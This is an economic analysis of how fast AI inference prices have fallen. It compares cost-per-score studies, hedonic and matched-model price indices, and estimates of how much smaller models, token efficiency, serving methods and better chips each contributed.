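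A 56-fold fall in price in six months is much steeper than even the early pace in Epoch AI's 2026 study, which works out to about 9-fold over two quarters. OpenAI cut GPT-5.6 Luna's output price roughly fivefold in July, and this probably explains much of the difference, since Dichter's examples of cheap, capable models come from the Luna line. If the August price was Luna's, the fall without that cut could have been as small as 11-fold.

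### Why the rates disagree

| Source or benchmark | What it measures | Period | Fall per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Appenzeller | Price per token | 2021–2024 | 10-fold |
| Epoch AI (2025) | Price per token | 2021–2025 | 9- to 900-fold |
| WeirdML | Cost per task | 2023–2025 | 33- to 146-fold |
| Erol and colleagues | Cost per correct answer, with expert | 2024–2025 | 3- and 24.5-fold |
| CatalystNeuro | Cost per task | 2025–2026 | About 30-fold |
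| Roodman and Bye | Cost per question | 2023–2026 | 13-fold |

Even when studies draw on the same models, their results depend heavily on whether they count tokens or questions and whether they include models that are not the cheapest. The example below uses five invented models that all score 70% on the same test.

| Model | Month of release | Price per million tokens | Tokens per question | Cost per question |
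|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | $16 | 1,000 | 1.6 cents |
| B | 6 | $4 | 2,000 | 0.8 cents |
| C | 6 | $16 | 1,000 | 1.6 cents |
| D | 12 | $1 | 4,000 | 0.4 cents |
| E | 12 | $16 | 1,000 | 1.6 cents |

Models C and E still sell at the old price, perhaps because they are faster or better at something outside the test. A researcher who follows only the cheapest options uses A, B and D. One who fits a line to the whole market uses all five. Fitting the logarithm of price or cost against the release date gives these rates of decline:

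| | Cheapest models only | All five models |
|---|---|---|
| Price per token | 16-fold per year | 4-fold per year |
| Cost per question | 4-fold per year | 2-fold per year |

Each figure is correct but measures something different. A buyer who switches to the cheapest adequate model and pays for every token cuts costs 4-fold. The 16-fold figure excludes the extra tokens that newer models use, and the 2-fold figure includes models that this buyer would never choose.

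Real data show both effects. For one GPQA Diamond score, Epoch AI found that the price per token fell 400-fold per year and the cost of running the test fell 200-fold, though the gap was smaller in the other five cases it checked. *The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2025), which counted every token and used data starting in April 2024, found that cost fell only 5- to 10-fold per year along the cost frontier. Including models off the frontier lowered the rate by almost half. But the cost per question falls faster than the price per token if newer models need fewer tokens than older ones, as in Epoch AI's example of o3 and GPT-5.6 Luna.

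The rate of decline also depends on the score chosen. On GPQA Diamond, Gundlach and colleagues found that costs fell 31-fold per year for the highest band of scores and 1.7-fold for the lowest. Part of the gap may exist because low scores are already so cheap to reach that little cost remains to cut. High scores were also first reached more recently, and their records start close to that point, when costs fall fastest. A fair test would compare low and high scores at the same length of time after each was first reached.

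### Whether 13-fold fits

The highest rates come from periods of less than a year, from prices per token, or from unusual fits. Estimates that cover at least a year and a half are closer together: 5- to 10-fold a year from Gundlach and colleagues, 10- to 12-fold from Appenzeller, about 30-fold on WeirdML with the standard fit, and 40-fold for GPT-4's level on GPQA Diamond. Epoch AI's 13-fold is near the middle of that group and looks sound as an average over several years. The first thing to check about a rate in the hundreds is how many months it covers.

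These studies share much of their evidence, so their agreement is less impressive than it would be among the same number of independent studies. Both Epoch AI studies used GPQA Diamond, as did Gundlach and colleagues and Erol and colleagues. Several of the studies took prices or costs from Artificial Analysis. One cheap model can therefore lower many of the measured costs at once. For example, Phi 4 is the final point on 9 of the 21 lines in Epoch AI's 2025 data.

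Phi 4 also illustrates a weakness of all these studies, which track whichever model is cheapest at a given score on a public test. It matched GPT-4o on GPQA Diamond and slightly beat it on MATH-500, at less than a sixtieth of the price. But on Chatbot Arena, where people judge the answers, it scored below the older GPT-4 Turbo. The cheapest model to match GPT-4o there, in Epoch AI's data, was Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash, and the fitted price fell about 180-fold per year instead of 900-fold. Human voters have biases, such as favoring a certain style, but a customer who chose Phi 4 for its test scores might well have been disappointed.

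Developers can also train their models for well-known tests, and Epoch AI thought this had become more common since 2024. Costs on WeirdML fell at least as fast as on the famous exams, which is some reassurance because developers have less reason to train for its small set of odd programming tasks. However, the cheapest model at a given score is only one of many on sale, and price indices that cover the whole market, such as Zhu's, fall far more slowly.

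## Price indices that cover every model on sale

Statisticians use price indices to turn spending into quantities, so an index has to cover everything customers might buy, including models that are a poor deal. Zhu's main index fell by about 40% (1.7-fold) per year between January 2025 and July 2026, compared with Epoch AI's 13-fold per year. A simpler index he built from the same price records fell by only 7% per year, because it treats new models differently.

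### Three models and two indices

A matched-model index compares each product's price with the price of the same product a month earlier and averages the changes. A new product has no earlier price, so it joins the index only in its second month, and any improvement it brought at launch never counts. A hedonic index uses regression to estimate how price depends on quality and tracks the price of a constant level of quality.

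In this invented example, three companies each launch a model at $10 per million tokens and then cut its price by 20 cents every six months. Each new model is better than the last.

| | Capability | January | July | Next January |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 1 point | $10.00 | $9.80 | $9.60 |
| Model B | 2 points | | $10.00 | $9.80 |
| Model C | 3 points | | | $10.00 |
| Matched-model index | | 100 | 98 | 96 |
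| Hedonic index | | 100 | 70 | 49 |

The matched-model index reflects only the 20-cent cuts. The hedonic index needs a value for capability, so suppose that in the wider market one extra point doubles the price. By the second January, the average model on sale has 2 points instead of 1 and costs about the same. At the old rate, a 2-point model would have cost $20, so the price of a given capability has roughly halved.

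A matched-model index can still work well if old products get cheaper when better ones arrive. Barbarino, Diercks and Miran (2026) explain in *Measurement of "Computer Software and Accessories" Inflation* that competition should push the old version's price down by the value of the new version's extra features, and the index then captures that discount. In the example, model A should drop to about $2.50 once model C sells for $10. But AI companies mostly leave the old price alone and let customers move to the new model. As a precedent, Zhu cites Byrne, Oliner and Sichel, who found that the official matched-model index for microprocessors understated the price decline once the list prices of older chips stopped falling.

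Epoch AI's method would also show almost no decline here. The cheapest model with at least 1 point costs $9.60 in the second January, 4% less than a year earlier. Fixed-performance cost falls when someone sells an old level of capability for less, while a hedonic index also falls when buyers get more capability for the same money. So a hedonic index doesn't mathematically have to fall more slowly than fixed-performance cost.

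### The hedonic regression

Zhu's regression covers every listing (one model on one provider's price list) in every month:

log(price) = α + β × capability + month effect + error

The coefficient β gives the premium for capability among models on sale at the same time. The month effect is the price level in that month with capability held constant, and the index comes from the month effects. Between any two months:

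change in month effect = change in average log price − β × change in average capability

In the example, β is ln 2, or 0.69. Over the year, the average log price falls by 0.02 and average capability rises by one point, so the month effect falls by 0.71. That leaves 49% of the original price.

The premium has to be estimated by comparing models on sale at the same time, so a market full of outdated models can distort it. A regression on models A, B and C alone would put β close to zero, because a 3-point model costs hardly more than a 1-point one. The hedonic index would then fall by only about 4%, like the matched-model index. Old models that stay on price lists can lower β in this way even if almost nobody buys them.

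Zhu re-estimated β in overlapping 13-month windows to allow it to change over time. If we take the capability scores at face value, β fell by about half, from 1.24 to 0.63 per standard deviation of capability. Old models that stay on sale may be part of the reason, though he doesn't test this.

### A decline that came entirely from new models

Zhu collected 21,024 posted prices for 3,208 models, mostly from archived web pages, and 4,605 benchmark scores for 782 models. He had both for 500 models. Each price is a per-token average that weights input three times as heavily as output. Every listing counts equally, however many customers it has.

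The matched-model index fell at a log rate of 0.07 per year. The hedonic index fell at 0.51, with a 95% interval from 0.11 to 0.89, or a fall of 10% to 59% per year. The average list price of the models on sale rose by 0.07 per year in logs, while rising capability lowered the hedonic index by 0.58, so better models account for the whole decline.

Half of that decline came in two months, February and September 2025. The index fell by about 14% in February, when DeepSeek-R1 and o3-mini entered Zhu's data, and by about 21% in September, when GPT-5 nano and GPT-5 mini were added. GPT-5 nano accounts for 43% of the September drop. Models already on sale contributed almost nothing to the decline in either month.

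From January to July 2026 the index rose by 0.05 in logs, with an interval from −0.19 to +0.28. The 40% yearly rate of decline therefore averages a 55% fall during 2025 with seven flat months, and it would be a poor basis for a forecast.

The index was flat in mid-2026, while Epoch AI's data show costs on FrontierMath dropping sharply. The two can differ because one cheap model can immediately cut the lowest cost of a score but has little weight in an index of the whole market. Zhu's data for July 2026 contain 295 listings, so if the price of one falls to a fifth, the average price falls by about half a percent.

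The first version of Zhu's paper put the yearly log rate at 0.73 because it included August 2026. Zhu had taken the August prices from live web pages instead of archived ones, and nearly all the listings changed with the source. But among the 203 models with a price in both July and August, the median price change was zero. He concluded that the August drop reflected the new source and ended the series in July. He discloses that he made this choice after seeing the August result, and the choice seems right. The rate is still sensitive to the series' endpoints, falling from 0.51 to 0.43 if the series starts one month later, in February 2025.

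### One capability score for every model

The regression needs a single measure of capability, but no benchmark has scores for every model. Zhu borrowed a method that testing agencies use to compare students who sat different exams. It fits one equation to all the scores at once:

ln(score / (1 − score)) = a × (capability − d) + error

Each benchmark has its own difficulty, *d*, and a value *a* that measures how sharply it separates strong models from weak ones. Zhu fixed the scale by setting *d* to 0 and *a* to 1 for GPQA Diamond. A model should therefore score 50% on that exam if its capability is 0, 73% if it is 1, and 88% if it is 2.

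Ten of the 64 benchmarks, which Zhu calls anchors, link older and newer models. Each has at least ten scores from models released before July 2024 and ten from later models. Any fault in the anchors affects the whole scale.

The capability scores are estimates, and some are based on very few tests. The method Zhu had committed to in advance draws 20 random values for each model from the range consistent with its scores, then combines the results. The added noise is unrelated to price, so it weakens the measured link between price and capability, reducing β to about 61% of its value without the noise. Treating every estimate as exact avoids this but ignores the uncertainty. Regression calibration is a compromise that moves the least certain estimates toward the average for models that entered the data in the same month.

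| Yearly log rate of decline | All ten anchors | Without six suspect anchors |
|---|---|---|
| Random draws (chosen in advance) | 0.51 (0.11 to 0.89) | 0.34 (−0.17 to 0.79) |
| Regression calibration | 0.75 (0.43 to 1.07) | 0.35 (0.00 to 0.71) |
| Estimates at face value | 0.89 (0.59 to 1.19) | 0.38 (0.04 to 0.72) |

Zhu says he doesn't know which treatment is correct. Random draws are known to weaken β, so 0.51 is probably too low if the ten anchors are sound, but the right-hand column is a reason to doubt that they are.

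### Suspect benchmarks

Contamination occurs when a model's training data include a benchmark's questions, or close copies of them, so that its score overstates its ability. Zhu planned to check for this by comparing models released before each benchmark with models released after it, since only the later ones could have trained on it. But seven of the ten anchor benchmarks are so old that almost every model in the data came later. He instead checked whether models from different years scored higher or lower on an anchor than their overall capability would predict.

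That test flagged six of the nine anchors it could cover: GPQA Diamond, MMLU, GSM8K, HellaSwag, WinoGrande and the ARC science questions. The pattern fits contamination, but models from different years also differ in other ways.

When Zhu rebuilt the scale without the six, the ranking of models hardly changed, with a correlation of 0.998 between the old and new rankings. But the measured price decline, taking the estimates at face value, fell by more than half, from 0.89 to 0.38.

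This can happen because the index depends on the distances between models as well as their order. The measured rise in average capability was similar on the two scales, at 1.48 and 1.55 standard deviations, but β fell from 1.00 to 0.48. Multiplying the rise by β gives a rough estimate of the total contribution of better models over the 18 months, about 1.5 in logs on the original scale and 0.7 on the new one. The fact that different benchmarks rank models alike is therefore not enough to defend a benchmark-based price index.

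The four remaining anchors may not be clean either. Zhu could run his original before-and-after comparison on three of them, OTIS Mock AIME, WeirdML and METR's test of how long a task a model can complete, and he flags all three in his appendix. MATH Level 5 has no flag, but it was too old for that comparison. The flags may have an innocent explanation, because all three tests came out between December 2024 and March 2025, as reasoning models were spreading. Comparing models from before and after those dates therefore also compares older designs with reasoning models.

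The audit also matters for Epoch AI's estimate, because GPQA Diamond is one of its five benchmarks and training models on the benchmark's questions would exaggerate the fall in cost. Contamination of one benchmark could not account for the whole result. Costs also fell fast on game puzzles, though Zhu's audit could not test those for contamination.

### The price of a completed task

Zhu also built indices of the price per completed task, multiplying each model's price by the output tokens it used on a fixed set of tests. These indices differ even in whether the price rose or fell.

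| Version of the index | Months covered | Yearly change in logs | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| One regression for all months | April 2025 to July 2026 | +0.31 | −0.61 to +1.45 |
| 7-month windows | September 2025 to July 2026 | +0.79 | −0.16 to +1.75 |
| 13-month windows | March to July 2026 | −0.48 | −1.45 to +0.62 |

Every interval includes zero, so the data establish neither a decline in the quality-adjusted price of a completed task nor a flat price. Artificial Analysis measured the token counts only once, in July or August 2026, so Zhu had to apply them to every earlier month. These indices would therefore miss any change a provider made to a model's token use after its release.

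Epoch AI's log rate of 2.54 lies outside all three intervals. This doesn't refute Epoch AI's rate, because Zhu's task prices cover only 14 of the 87 models on Epoch AI's cost frontier.

### The OECD's index

The OECD publishes its own quality-adjusted price index. *Developments in Artificial Intelligence markets* (André, Bétin and colleagues, 2025) reported an average fall of 80% in two years. Zhu dates that fall to between March 2023 and January 2025, which gives a log rate of 0.88 per year, and notes that the figure also covers image and sound models. The OECD's *Artificial Intelligence markets* gave an update for text models alone, with a fall of nearly 80% between January 2024 and April 2026. That is a log rate of about 0.7 per year, or a halving roughly every year.

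The prices come from the public catalogs of 51 cloud providers. When several providers sell the same model, the OECD averages their prices, so a single cheap seller has less influence than it would in a study of the lowest cost. Quality is an average of scores on several benchmarks, including MMLU and GPQA, so Zhu's doubts about contamination apply here too.

Unlike Zhu's price per token, the OECD's price includes an adjustment for hidden reasoning. The OECD multiplies the output price by a reasoning coefficient, which its note on the method, *AIKoD data*, defines as final output tokens divided by total output tokens. Taken literally, this definition would make a model look cheaper the more it reasons. In OpenAI's sample bill, the customer saw 162 of 1,186 output tokens, so the coefficient would be 0.14, but each visible token actually cost 7.3 times the list price. The OECD presumably uses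 the inverse ratio, and the definition is a mistake. If not, its index overstates the fall in prices as reasoning models spread.

André and colleagues also found that 30% of the models offering the best combination of price and quality stopped doing so each month. At that pace, a model stays among the best deals for a little over three months on average. Firms that review their choice of model once a year will usually be paying for one that is no longer among the best deals.

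### How official statistics treat software

The Bureau of Labor Statistics, which compiles US consumer prices, uses matched models for software and makes no hedonic adjustment. The Bureau of Economic Analysis uses the same software index in its measure of consumer spending. According to Barbarino and colleagues at the Federal Reserve, that index fell about 5% per year for 25 years. Between November 2025 and March 2026 it rose at an annualized rate of 73%, or about 20% in four months. The Richmond Fed put the increase over the year to May 2026 at 14.5%, the highest since the series began in 1977.

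Software prices can rise while AI prices fall because the index covers what households buy, such as applications and games, rather than tokens sold to developers. It also includes flash drives, whose prices rose by about 70% as AI data centers bought up memory chips. Some of the increase may come from mismeasured quality. If a spreadsheet program adds an AI assistant and its subscription price rises, a matched-model index counts the whole increase as inflation.

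Barbarino and colleagues tried a rough correction. They compared successive models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google and found an average improvement of 39.4% across 117 benchmark comparisons over about the same four months. If a quarter of that gain reached consumer software, the annualized rise in software prices would shrink from 74% to 31%. If half did, the rise would fall almost to zero.

The correction depends almost entirely on that assumed share, and a percentage gain in a score is an odd way to measure quality. Going from 2% to 4% on a hard test counts as a 100% improvement, while going from 90% to 95% counts as only 6%, even though it halves the errors. Zhu's audit found the same weakness in a more careful scale, because the result still depends on how far apart the scores place the models.

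Their adjusted totals for the whole category are even lower, at 22% and 1%, because they also subtract the contribution of flash drives and blank discs. That subtraction looks mistaken, since they estimate that storage media rose by 71% and software by 74%. Removing storage media should therefore barely change the average rise.

*Is Software Eating the World?* (Bontadini, Corrado and colleagues, 2026) finds that no official index captures the fall in AI prices and offers a trial index. Zhu also points to Brookings' *Counting AI*, which proposes experimental software indices that use benchmark scores. The choice of index affects estimates of economic growth. If spending on AI doubles in a year, a 7% fall in prices means that customers bought about 2.1 times as much AI, while a 40% fall means they bought 3.3 times as much.

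### How much the rates really disagree

| Measure | Yearly log rate | Cost of $100 of use a year later | What it describes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI's fixed-performance cost | 2.54 | $8 | The lowest cost of a set score, for a buyer who always switches |
| Zhang and colleagues' hedonic index | 1.2 | $29 | The price of a given capability, with heavily used models counting most |
| OECD index for text models | 0.7 | $50 | Cloud catalog prices, adjusted for quality |
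| Zhu's hedonic index | 0.51 | $60 | The price of a given capability, with every listing counting equally |
| Zhu's matched-model index | 0.07 | $93 | The price of staying with the same model |

The top and bottom rows can both be true of the same market in the same year. A firm that keeps the same model for a year pays about 7% less per token, while a firm that needs only a fixed test score and always switches to the cheapest way of reaching it pays about 92% less per question. Zhu's two indices are also compatible, because the matched-model index leaves out the improvements that the hedonic index is meant to capture.

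The two hedonic indices are harder to reconcile. *The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital* (Zhang, Zhang and Xu, 2026) estimates the faster fall, 71% per year, after weighting models by use and holding capability, speed and several other features constant. Its data cover a longer period, starting in February 2024, but this doesn't explain the gap, because Zhu's index from that month falls at only 0.26 per year, with an interval that includes zero.

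Weighting probably explains more of it. For 56 models with usage data in 2025, Zhu found a hedonic decline of 1.94 log points per year (about 7-fold) with equal weights and 3.07 (about 22-fold) with weights based on tokens used. For popular models, then, a hedonic index can fall as fast as Epoch AI's measure. The sample is small and the second estimate ranges from 1.70 to 4.06, but the result suggests that much of the slowness of Zhu's main index comes from counting thousands of prices that few customers pay.

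Estimates for the cheapest models still differ. Zhu also tracked the lowest price per token among models above a fixed level of capability, which is close to what Epoch AI measured. For the level of the median model in January 2025, that price fell at a log rate of 0.46 per year, or about 1.6-fold per year. For a level that only the top quarter of models had reached by then, it fell at a log rate of 0.84, or 2.3-fold per year. Even the faster rate is well below Epoch AI's 13-fold per year and below the 5- to 10-fold that Gundlach and colleagues found.

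Several differences would make Zhu's measured decline slower than Epoch AI's. He tracks price per token, which misses any saving from models that need fewer tokens. That saving was a large part of the drop in cost from o3 to GPT-5.6 Luna. His series begins after the unusually fast declines of 2024, and it may end too early to include Luna's price cut. His capability score also draws on many tests, so a small model that does well on GPQA Diamond but poorly elsewhere may not qualify. If this last difference accounts for much of the gap, it supports Epoch AI's earlier warning that the fast decline may partly be an artifact of using benchmarks.

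## Studies of what makes fixed performance cheaper

The price of one answer from an AI model is the product of four quantities:

price = tokens × active parameters × cost per parameter × markup

A model's parameters are the numbers it learned in training, and its active parameters are the ones it uses to produce each token. The cost per parameter is what the provider spends on chips, power and buildings to run one token through one parameter. The markup is the price divided by the provider's cost, so a provider that sells at cost has a markup of 1.

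Because these quantities multiply, the price can fall very fast without a breakthrough in any one of them. If each fell by a factor of 1.9 in a year, the price would fall 13-fold, which is Epoch AI's average. The quantities also affect one another. A small model may have to reason for longer than a large one to reach the same answer, in which case the extra tokens offset some of the saving from using fewer parameters.

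### Smaller models

According to an earlier analysis by Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, the cost of running a model depends most on its number of active parameters. The arithmetic for each token and the data the chip must fetch from memory both grow in proportion to that number, so a model with a tenth as many active parameters costs very roughly a tenth as much per token.

One way to get a large model's ability from a small model is distillation, in which the small model learns to imitate the large one. Another is to train the small model on better data, or on much more of it. A common rule for getting the best model from a fixed training budget is to use about 20 tokens of text per parameter. Meta trained Llama 3 8B, which has 8 billion parameters, on 15 trillion tokens, or almost 1,900 per parameter. The extra training cost Meta more, but it let users get the same performance from a smaller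 model that is cheaper to run. Fixed-performance cost includes that saving but not the extra training cost.

A mixture-of-experts model consists of many sub-networks, called experts, and a router that picks a few of them for each token. Kimi K2, which the Chinese company Moonshot AI released in 2025, has about a trillion parameters but uses only about 32 billion at a time. Among open-weight models on GPQA Diamond, Gundlach and colleagues found that ordinary "dense" models were the cheapest way to reach low scores but leveled off at around 60%. Mixture-of-experts models were the cheapest option at many higher scores. They also tended to be newer, with better data and training, so their cost advantage isn't due only to the design.

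Together, these methods have greatly reduced the model size needed for a given level of performance. In 2022, Google's PaLM scored above 60% on MMLU with 540 billion parameters. Two years later, Microsoft's Phi-3-mini passed the same threshold with 3.8 billion, 142 times fewer.

Xiao, Cai and colleagues (2025) turned this kind of comparison into a rate in *Densing Law of LLMs*. They trained a series of small reference models with a single recipe and used them to estimate how scores rise with size. This let them calculate how large a reference model would have to be to match any other model. A model's capability density is that size divided by the model's actual size, so a 4-billion-parameter model that performs like a 12-billion-parameter reference model has a density of 3.

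The highest density among open-weight models doubled about every 3.5 months. At that pace, the number of parameters needed for a given score falls 11-fold per year. If price were proportional to the number of parameters, smaller models alone would explain nearly all of the 13-fold annual fall in price that Epoch AI found.

That is probably too generous. Density depends on scores on popular exams such as MMLU, one of the benchmarks that Zhu's audit flagged, and it doesn't account for how many tokens a model writes. The trend also follows the record holder, which may be unusually good at exams for its size. Xiao and colleagues checked models that developers had made by pruning or distilling larger ones, and found that most were less dense than the originals. Shrinking a model saves money but doesn't by itself guarantee more ability per parameter.

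### Fewer tokens

Developers can shorten a model's reasoning by rewarding short correct solutions in training. More capable models also use fewer tokens on mistaken approaches.

Until 2025, token use mostly pushed costs up, because reasoning models wrote far more than their predecessors. In more recent examples, token use has fallen. If the starting model was o3, GPT-5.6 Luna matched its GPQA Diamond score with about 22 times fewer tokens, and Epoch AI's Jean-Stanislas Denain found newer models matching older scores with fewer tokens on FrontierMath, according to gu-log's *AI Inference Costs Drop 5-10x Every Year* (2026). These comparisons are too few to give a yearly rate for the whole market.

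### Cheaper serving

Providers can also run the same model for less by storing its parameters at lower precision. Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* uses the example of Kimi K2.6, which has a trillion parameters. Before the chips can process a batch of prompts, they have to move all of those parameters from memory to the processing units. That is 500 gigabytes at 4 bits per parameter, compared with 2,000 at 16 bits, the precision at which developers train most models. The lower precision introduces small rounding errors, which can make answers slightly worse.

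Batching spreads that traffic over many customers. SemiAnalysis' *AI Inference Glossary* compares it to putting several passengers on one bus. A prompt processed alone needs all 500 gigabytes, but in a batch of 100, each prompt's share is 5 gigabytes. Batch size is limited because each conversation takes up its own memory and bigger batches make customers wait. Providers can charge more per token for faster answers, a trade-off that Epoch AI has modeled.

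Speculative decoding uses processor capacity that would otherwise sit idle. A small draft model guesses the next few tokens, and the large model checks all the guesses in one pass, which takes little longer than producing a single token. The large model keeps the guesses up to the first one it rejects. Google researchers introduced the method and got identical output two to three times as fast. It saves less money on a busy system, where large batches already keep the processors occupied.

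Caching avoids processing the same text twice. An AI agent that writes software sends the growing record of its work back to the model at every step, and most of that record hasn't changed. In the agentic coding work that SemiAnalysis, a research firm that covers the chip industry, used for its tests, more than 95% of the input came from the cache. At the GPT-5.6 rates described earlier, with 90% off cached text and a 25% premium for storing new text, a 95% hit rate lowers the input bill by 84%:

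0.95 × 0.10 + 0.05 × 1.25 = 0.16 of the full price

Caching probably contributed little to the 13-fold fall, because Epoch AI's benchmarks consist of short, separate questions with little text to reuse. The cost of running agents may have fallen in ways these benchmarks don't measure.

### Better chips

The computing performance a dollar buys has grown by about 49% per year since 2023, with a 90% interval from 36% to 66%, according to Epoch AI. For each quarter, Epoch AI divided the total performance of the AI chips sold by what buyers paid, adjusted for inflation. Performance per dollar rose by about 6% per year until mid-2024, then roughly doubled each year as Nvidia's Blackwell chips took over the market.

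Some of the differences in performance per dollar between chips come from profit margins. Google's TPU v6e offers 5.9 times as much performance per dollar as Nvidia's H100, partly because Epoch AI prices the TPU at what Google pays its manufacturing partners, whereas the H100's price includes Nvidia's profit. An AI company that switches from bought chips to its own can therefore cut its costs without any advance in chip technology.

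These figures also use the peak speeds on specification sheets, which are a poor guide to how many tokens a chip can serve. A chip generating text one token at a time often spends much of its time waiting for data from memory. Jobs vary in how much arithmetic and memory they need, and *Heterogeneous Computing* (2026) argues that AI agents now differ so much in these needs that no single kind of system suits them all.

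Measured gains can be far larger than chip specifications suggest. By its specifications, Nvidia's GB300 gives 2.3 times as much computing per dollar as an H100. In tests by SemiAnalysis, a GB300 system achieved up to 65 times the performance of an H100 system when both used 8-bit arithmetic, and up to 100 times when the newer system used 4-bit. Lower precision thus raised the best result by a factor of about 1.5. Neither figure accounts for the GB300's higher price. Nvidia, which sells the chips, credits its Blackwell generation with cutting independent hosts' cost per token by up to 10-fold.

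Epoch AI has tried to measure the typical gain. *Changing how we measure AI chip inference performance* (Li, 2026) introduced an index that accounts for memory and communication between chips as well as raw computing speed. In November 2026, Li applied the index to chip sales data in *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year*, and estimated that the world's capacity to run AI agents had grown 4.6-fold while its capacity for 8-bit arithmetic had grown 2.6-fold. Each unit of arithmetic capacity therefore came with about 1.8 times as much capacity to run agents as a year earlier.

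Both totals include the purchase of more chips, so the 4.6-fold growth does not mean that cost fell 4.6-fold. The ratio of 1.8 is more relevant here, and it suggests that estimates based on computing speed alone understate how much chips have contributed to cheaper answers.

### How Gundlach and colleagues separated the causes

*The Price of Progress* is the most direct attempt to divide the price fall among its causes. Gundlach and colleagues took the cheapest provider's token prices for each model from archived copies of Artificial Analysis's website, covering April 2024 to November 2025. They multiplied these prices by the number of tokens each model used in Epoch AI's benchmark runs. GPQA Diamond had the most data, with 138 prices for 93 models. SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software bugs, had only 21 prices for 19 models.

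For each benchmark, they fitted this equation:

log(cost of the run) = β₀ + β₁ × ln(score / (1 − score)) + β₂ × time + error

The coefficient β₁ measures how much more a better score costs at a given time, and β₂ is the yearly change in log cost for a given score. On GPQA Diamond, β₂ was about −1.67, so after a year the same score cost e^−1.67, or 19%, of its original cost, a 5.3-fold fall.

The main sample includes only models that were on the cost frontier at the time. Gundlach and colleagues then repeated the analysis with open-weight models alone. Anyone with suitable hardware can run and sell these models, so competition should keep their prices close to the cost of serving them. A fall in their prices should therefore come from technical progress instead of shrinking profits.

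Finally, they divided the open-weight rates by 1.43 to remove the effect of cheaper hardware. The result is their estimate of algorithmic efficiency, which they define broadly to include distillation, better training data and mixture-of-experts designs.

| Yearly fall, with 90% interval | GPQA Diamond | OTIS Mock AIME |
|---|---|---|
| All models on the frontier | 5.3-fold (2.4 to 11.5) | 11.7-fold (5.3 to 25.9) |
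| Open-weight models on their frontier | 4.6-fold (2.2 to 9.6) | 4.7-fold (1.9 to 11.3) |
| The same, after removing hardware | 3.2-fold (1.5 to 6.8) | 3.3-fold (1.4 to 7.9) |
| All open-weight models, before removing hardware | 1.2-fold (0.6 to 2.4) | 2.7-fold (1.4 to 5.2) |

On SWE-bench Verified, the estimated fall in cost was 4.7-fold, but the interval runs from 0.7 to 32, so costs may have risen. The benchmark had too few open-weight models to repeat the analysis.

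Dividing one of the first two rows by the other gives a rough estimate of how much competition contributed, a factor of 1.2 per year on GPQA Diamond and 2.5 on OTIS Mock AIME. The intervals overlap so much that chance could explain the difference. The cost of GPQA Diamond scores between 40% and 60% also dropped suddenly for proprietary models but not for open-weight models, which is some further evidence of competition.

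The distinction matters for forecasts because, as Gundlach and colleagues pointed out in their earlier analysis, competition can lower a price only until it reaches cost, while technical progress can continue. Markups can also grow again. In Epoch AI's essay on the compute crunch, Sevilla found that demand for tokens was growing much faster than the capacity to supply them, which would let providers charge more.

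### How firm the threefold estimate is

The result depends largely on whether the price of an open-weight model tracks its cost. A constant markup, such as 30%, doesn't distort the result, because prices still fall at the same rate as costs, but a changing markup does. Speed is a harder problem because the cheapest host may be slow. If hosts began to offer slower service at lower prices during those 19 months, the worse service would appear as progress in the regression. When a reader of the earlier analysis raised this point, its authors agreed that many hosts set prices with fast responses in mind, but hoped that taking the lowest price for each model would reduce the problem.

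The choice of sample has a larger effect. When every open-weight model is included, the cost of a given GPQA Diamond score fell only 1.2-fold per year. Dividing by 1.43 gives 0.85-fold, which would mean that algorithmic efficiency got worse. A real decline is hard to believe. Gundlach and colleagues suggest that developers build many models for speed or for skills that the benchmark doesn't test. The threefold rate therefore describes progress among the most economical models, and a typical new release may offer a much smaller saving on a given test.

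Gundlach and colleagues left out price increases, and this could make costs appear to fall faster than they did. The increases mostly happened when a cheap host stopped offering an old model, but customers who depended on that model did have to pay more. The researchers also treated repeated prices for one model as separate observations. Those prices share the model's score and token count, so the intervals in the table are probably too narrow.

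The hardware adjustment appears to contain an error. In their appendix, the cost of a fixed amount of computing falls by 30% per year, which gives a factor of 1/0.7, or 1.43. But the Epoch AI page they cite is titled *Performance per dollar improves around 30% each year*, and a 30% improvement is a factor of 1.3. The table below divides the open-weight rate of about 4.6-fold under different assumptions about chips.

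| Yearly improvement in chips | Factor | Left for algorithms |
|---|---|---|
| 30% more performance per dollar, as in the cited title | 1.3 | 3.5-fold |
| 30% lower cost, as Gundlach and colleagues assumed | 1.43 | 3.2-fold |
| Epoch AI's current estimate | 1.49 | 3.1-fold |
| Chips bought in 2025 against those bought in 2024 | 1.91 | 2.4-fold |
| Current estimate, with Li's ratio of 1.8 for memory and communication | 2.6 | 1.7-fold |

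The error matters little, because 1.43 lies between the correct factor for the old source and the newer estimate. The last two rows matter more. Providers keep chips for years, so the improvement in newly bought chips overstates the improvement in the chips serving customers, and Li's ratio comes from a later period. Even with these caveats, hardware may account for a good part of the "algorithmic" gain.

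The earlier analysis offers a partial check because it needed no hardware adjustment. It compared the prices of old and new models at a single time, mostly in May 2025, when every host had access to current chips. A regression on open-weight models found that prices fell about 3- to 4-fold per year. Tracking only the cheapest models in each score band gave an average of about 12-fold per year. The lower estimate is close to the later threefold rate, but the higher one shows how much the result depends on the method. Both estimates used prices per token and ignored how many tokens each model needed.

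Gundlach and colleagues also cite an experimental study by Saad-Falcon and colleagues, which found a 3.1-fold improvement in energy efficiency between 2023 and 2025, excluding hardware gains. That is about 1.8-fold per year, which is closer to the bottom row of the table than to Gundlach and colleagues' own result.

Improvements in models and the software that runs them have plausibly cut the price of a given score by a factor of perhaps two to four each year, well below the 11-fold rate that the Densing Law implies. The gap suggests either that prices don't fall in proportion to parameter counts or that the densest models' scores partly reflect the choice of benchmarks.

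### A rough account of the 13-fold fall

Combining these estimates with Epoch AI's average gives a first idea of what remains to explain:

- 13 / 1.49 for chips = 8.7
- 8.7 / 3 for algorithms = 2.9

On a log scale, chips account for about 16% of the fall in cost and algorithms for about 43%. The remaining two-fifths or so corresponds to a factor of 2.9 per year.

Much of that unexplained 2.9 may be the difference between the two studies' totals, so it can't be treated as the effect of competition. The 13-fold rate comes from five benchmarks between 2023 and 2026. The threefold rate comes from two benchmarks over 19 months, during which Gundlach and colleagues found a total fall of only 5- to 10-fold. Their period excludes the early price cuts of 2023 and the large cut to GPT-5.6 Luna in 2026.

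The uncertainty in the algorithmic estimate alone puts the unexplained factor anywhere from 1.3 to 5.7. These values come from replacing the estimate of 3 with the ends of the GPQA Diamond interval, 6.8 and 1.5.

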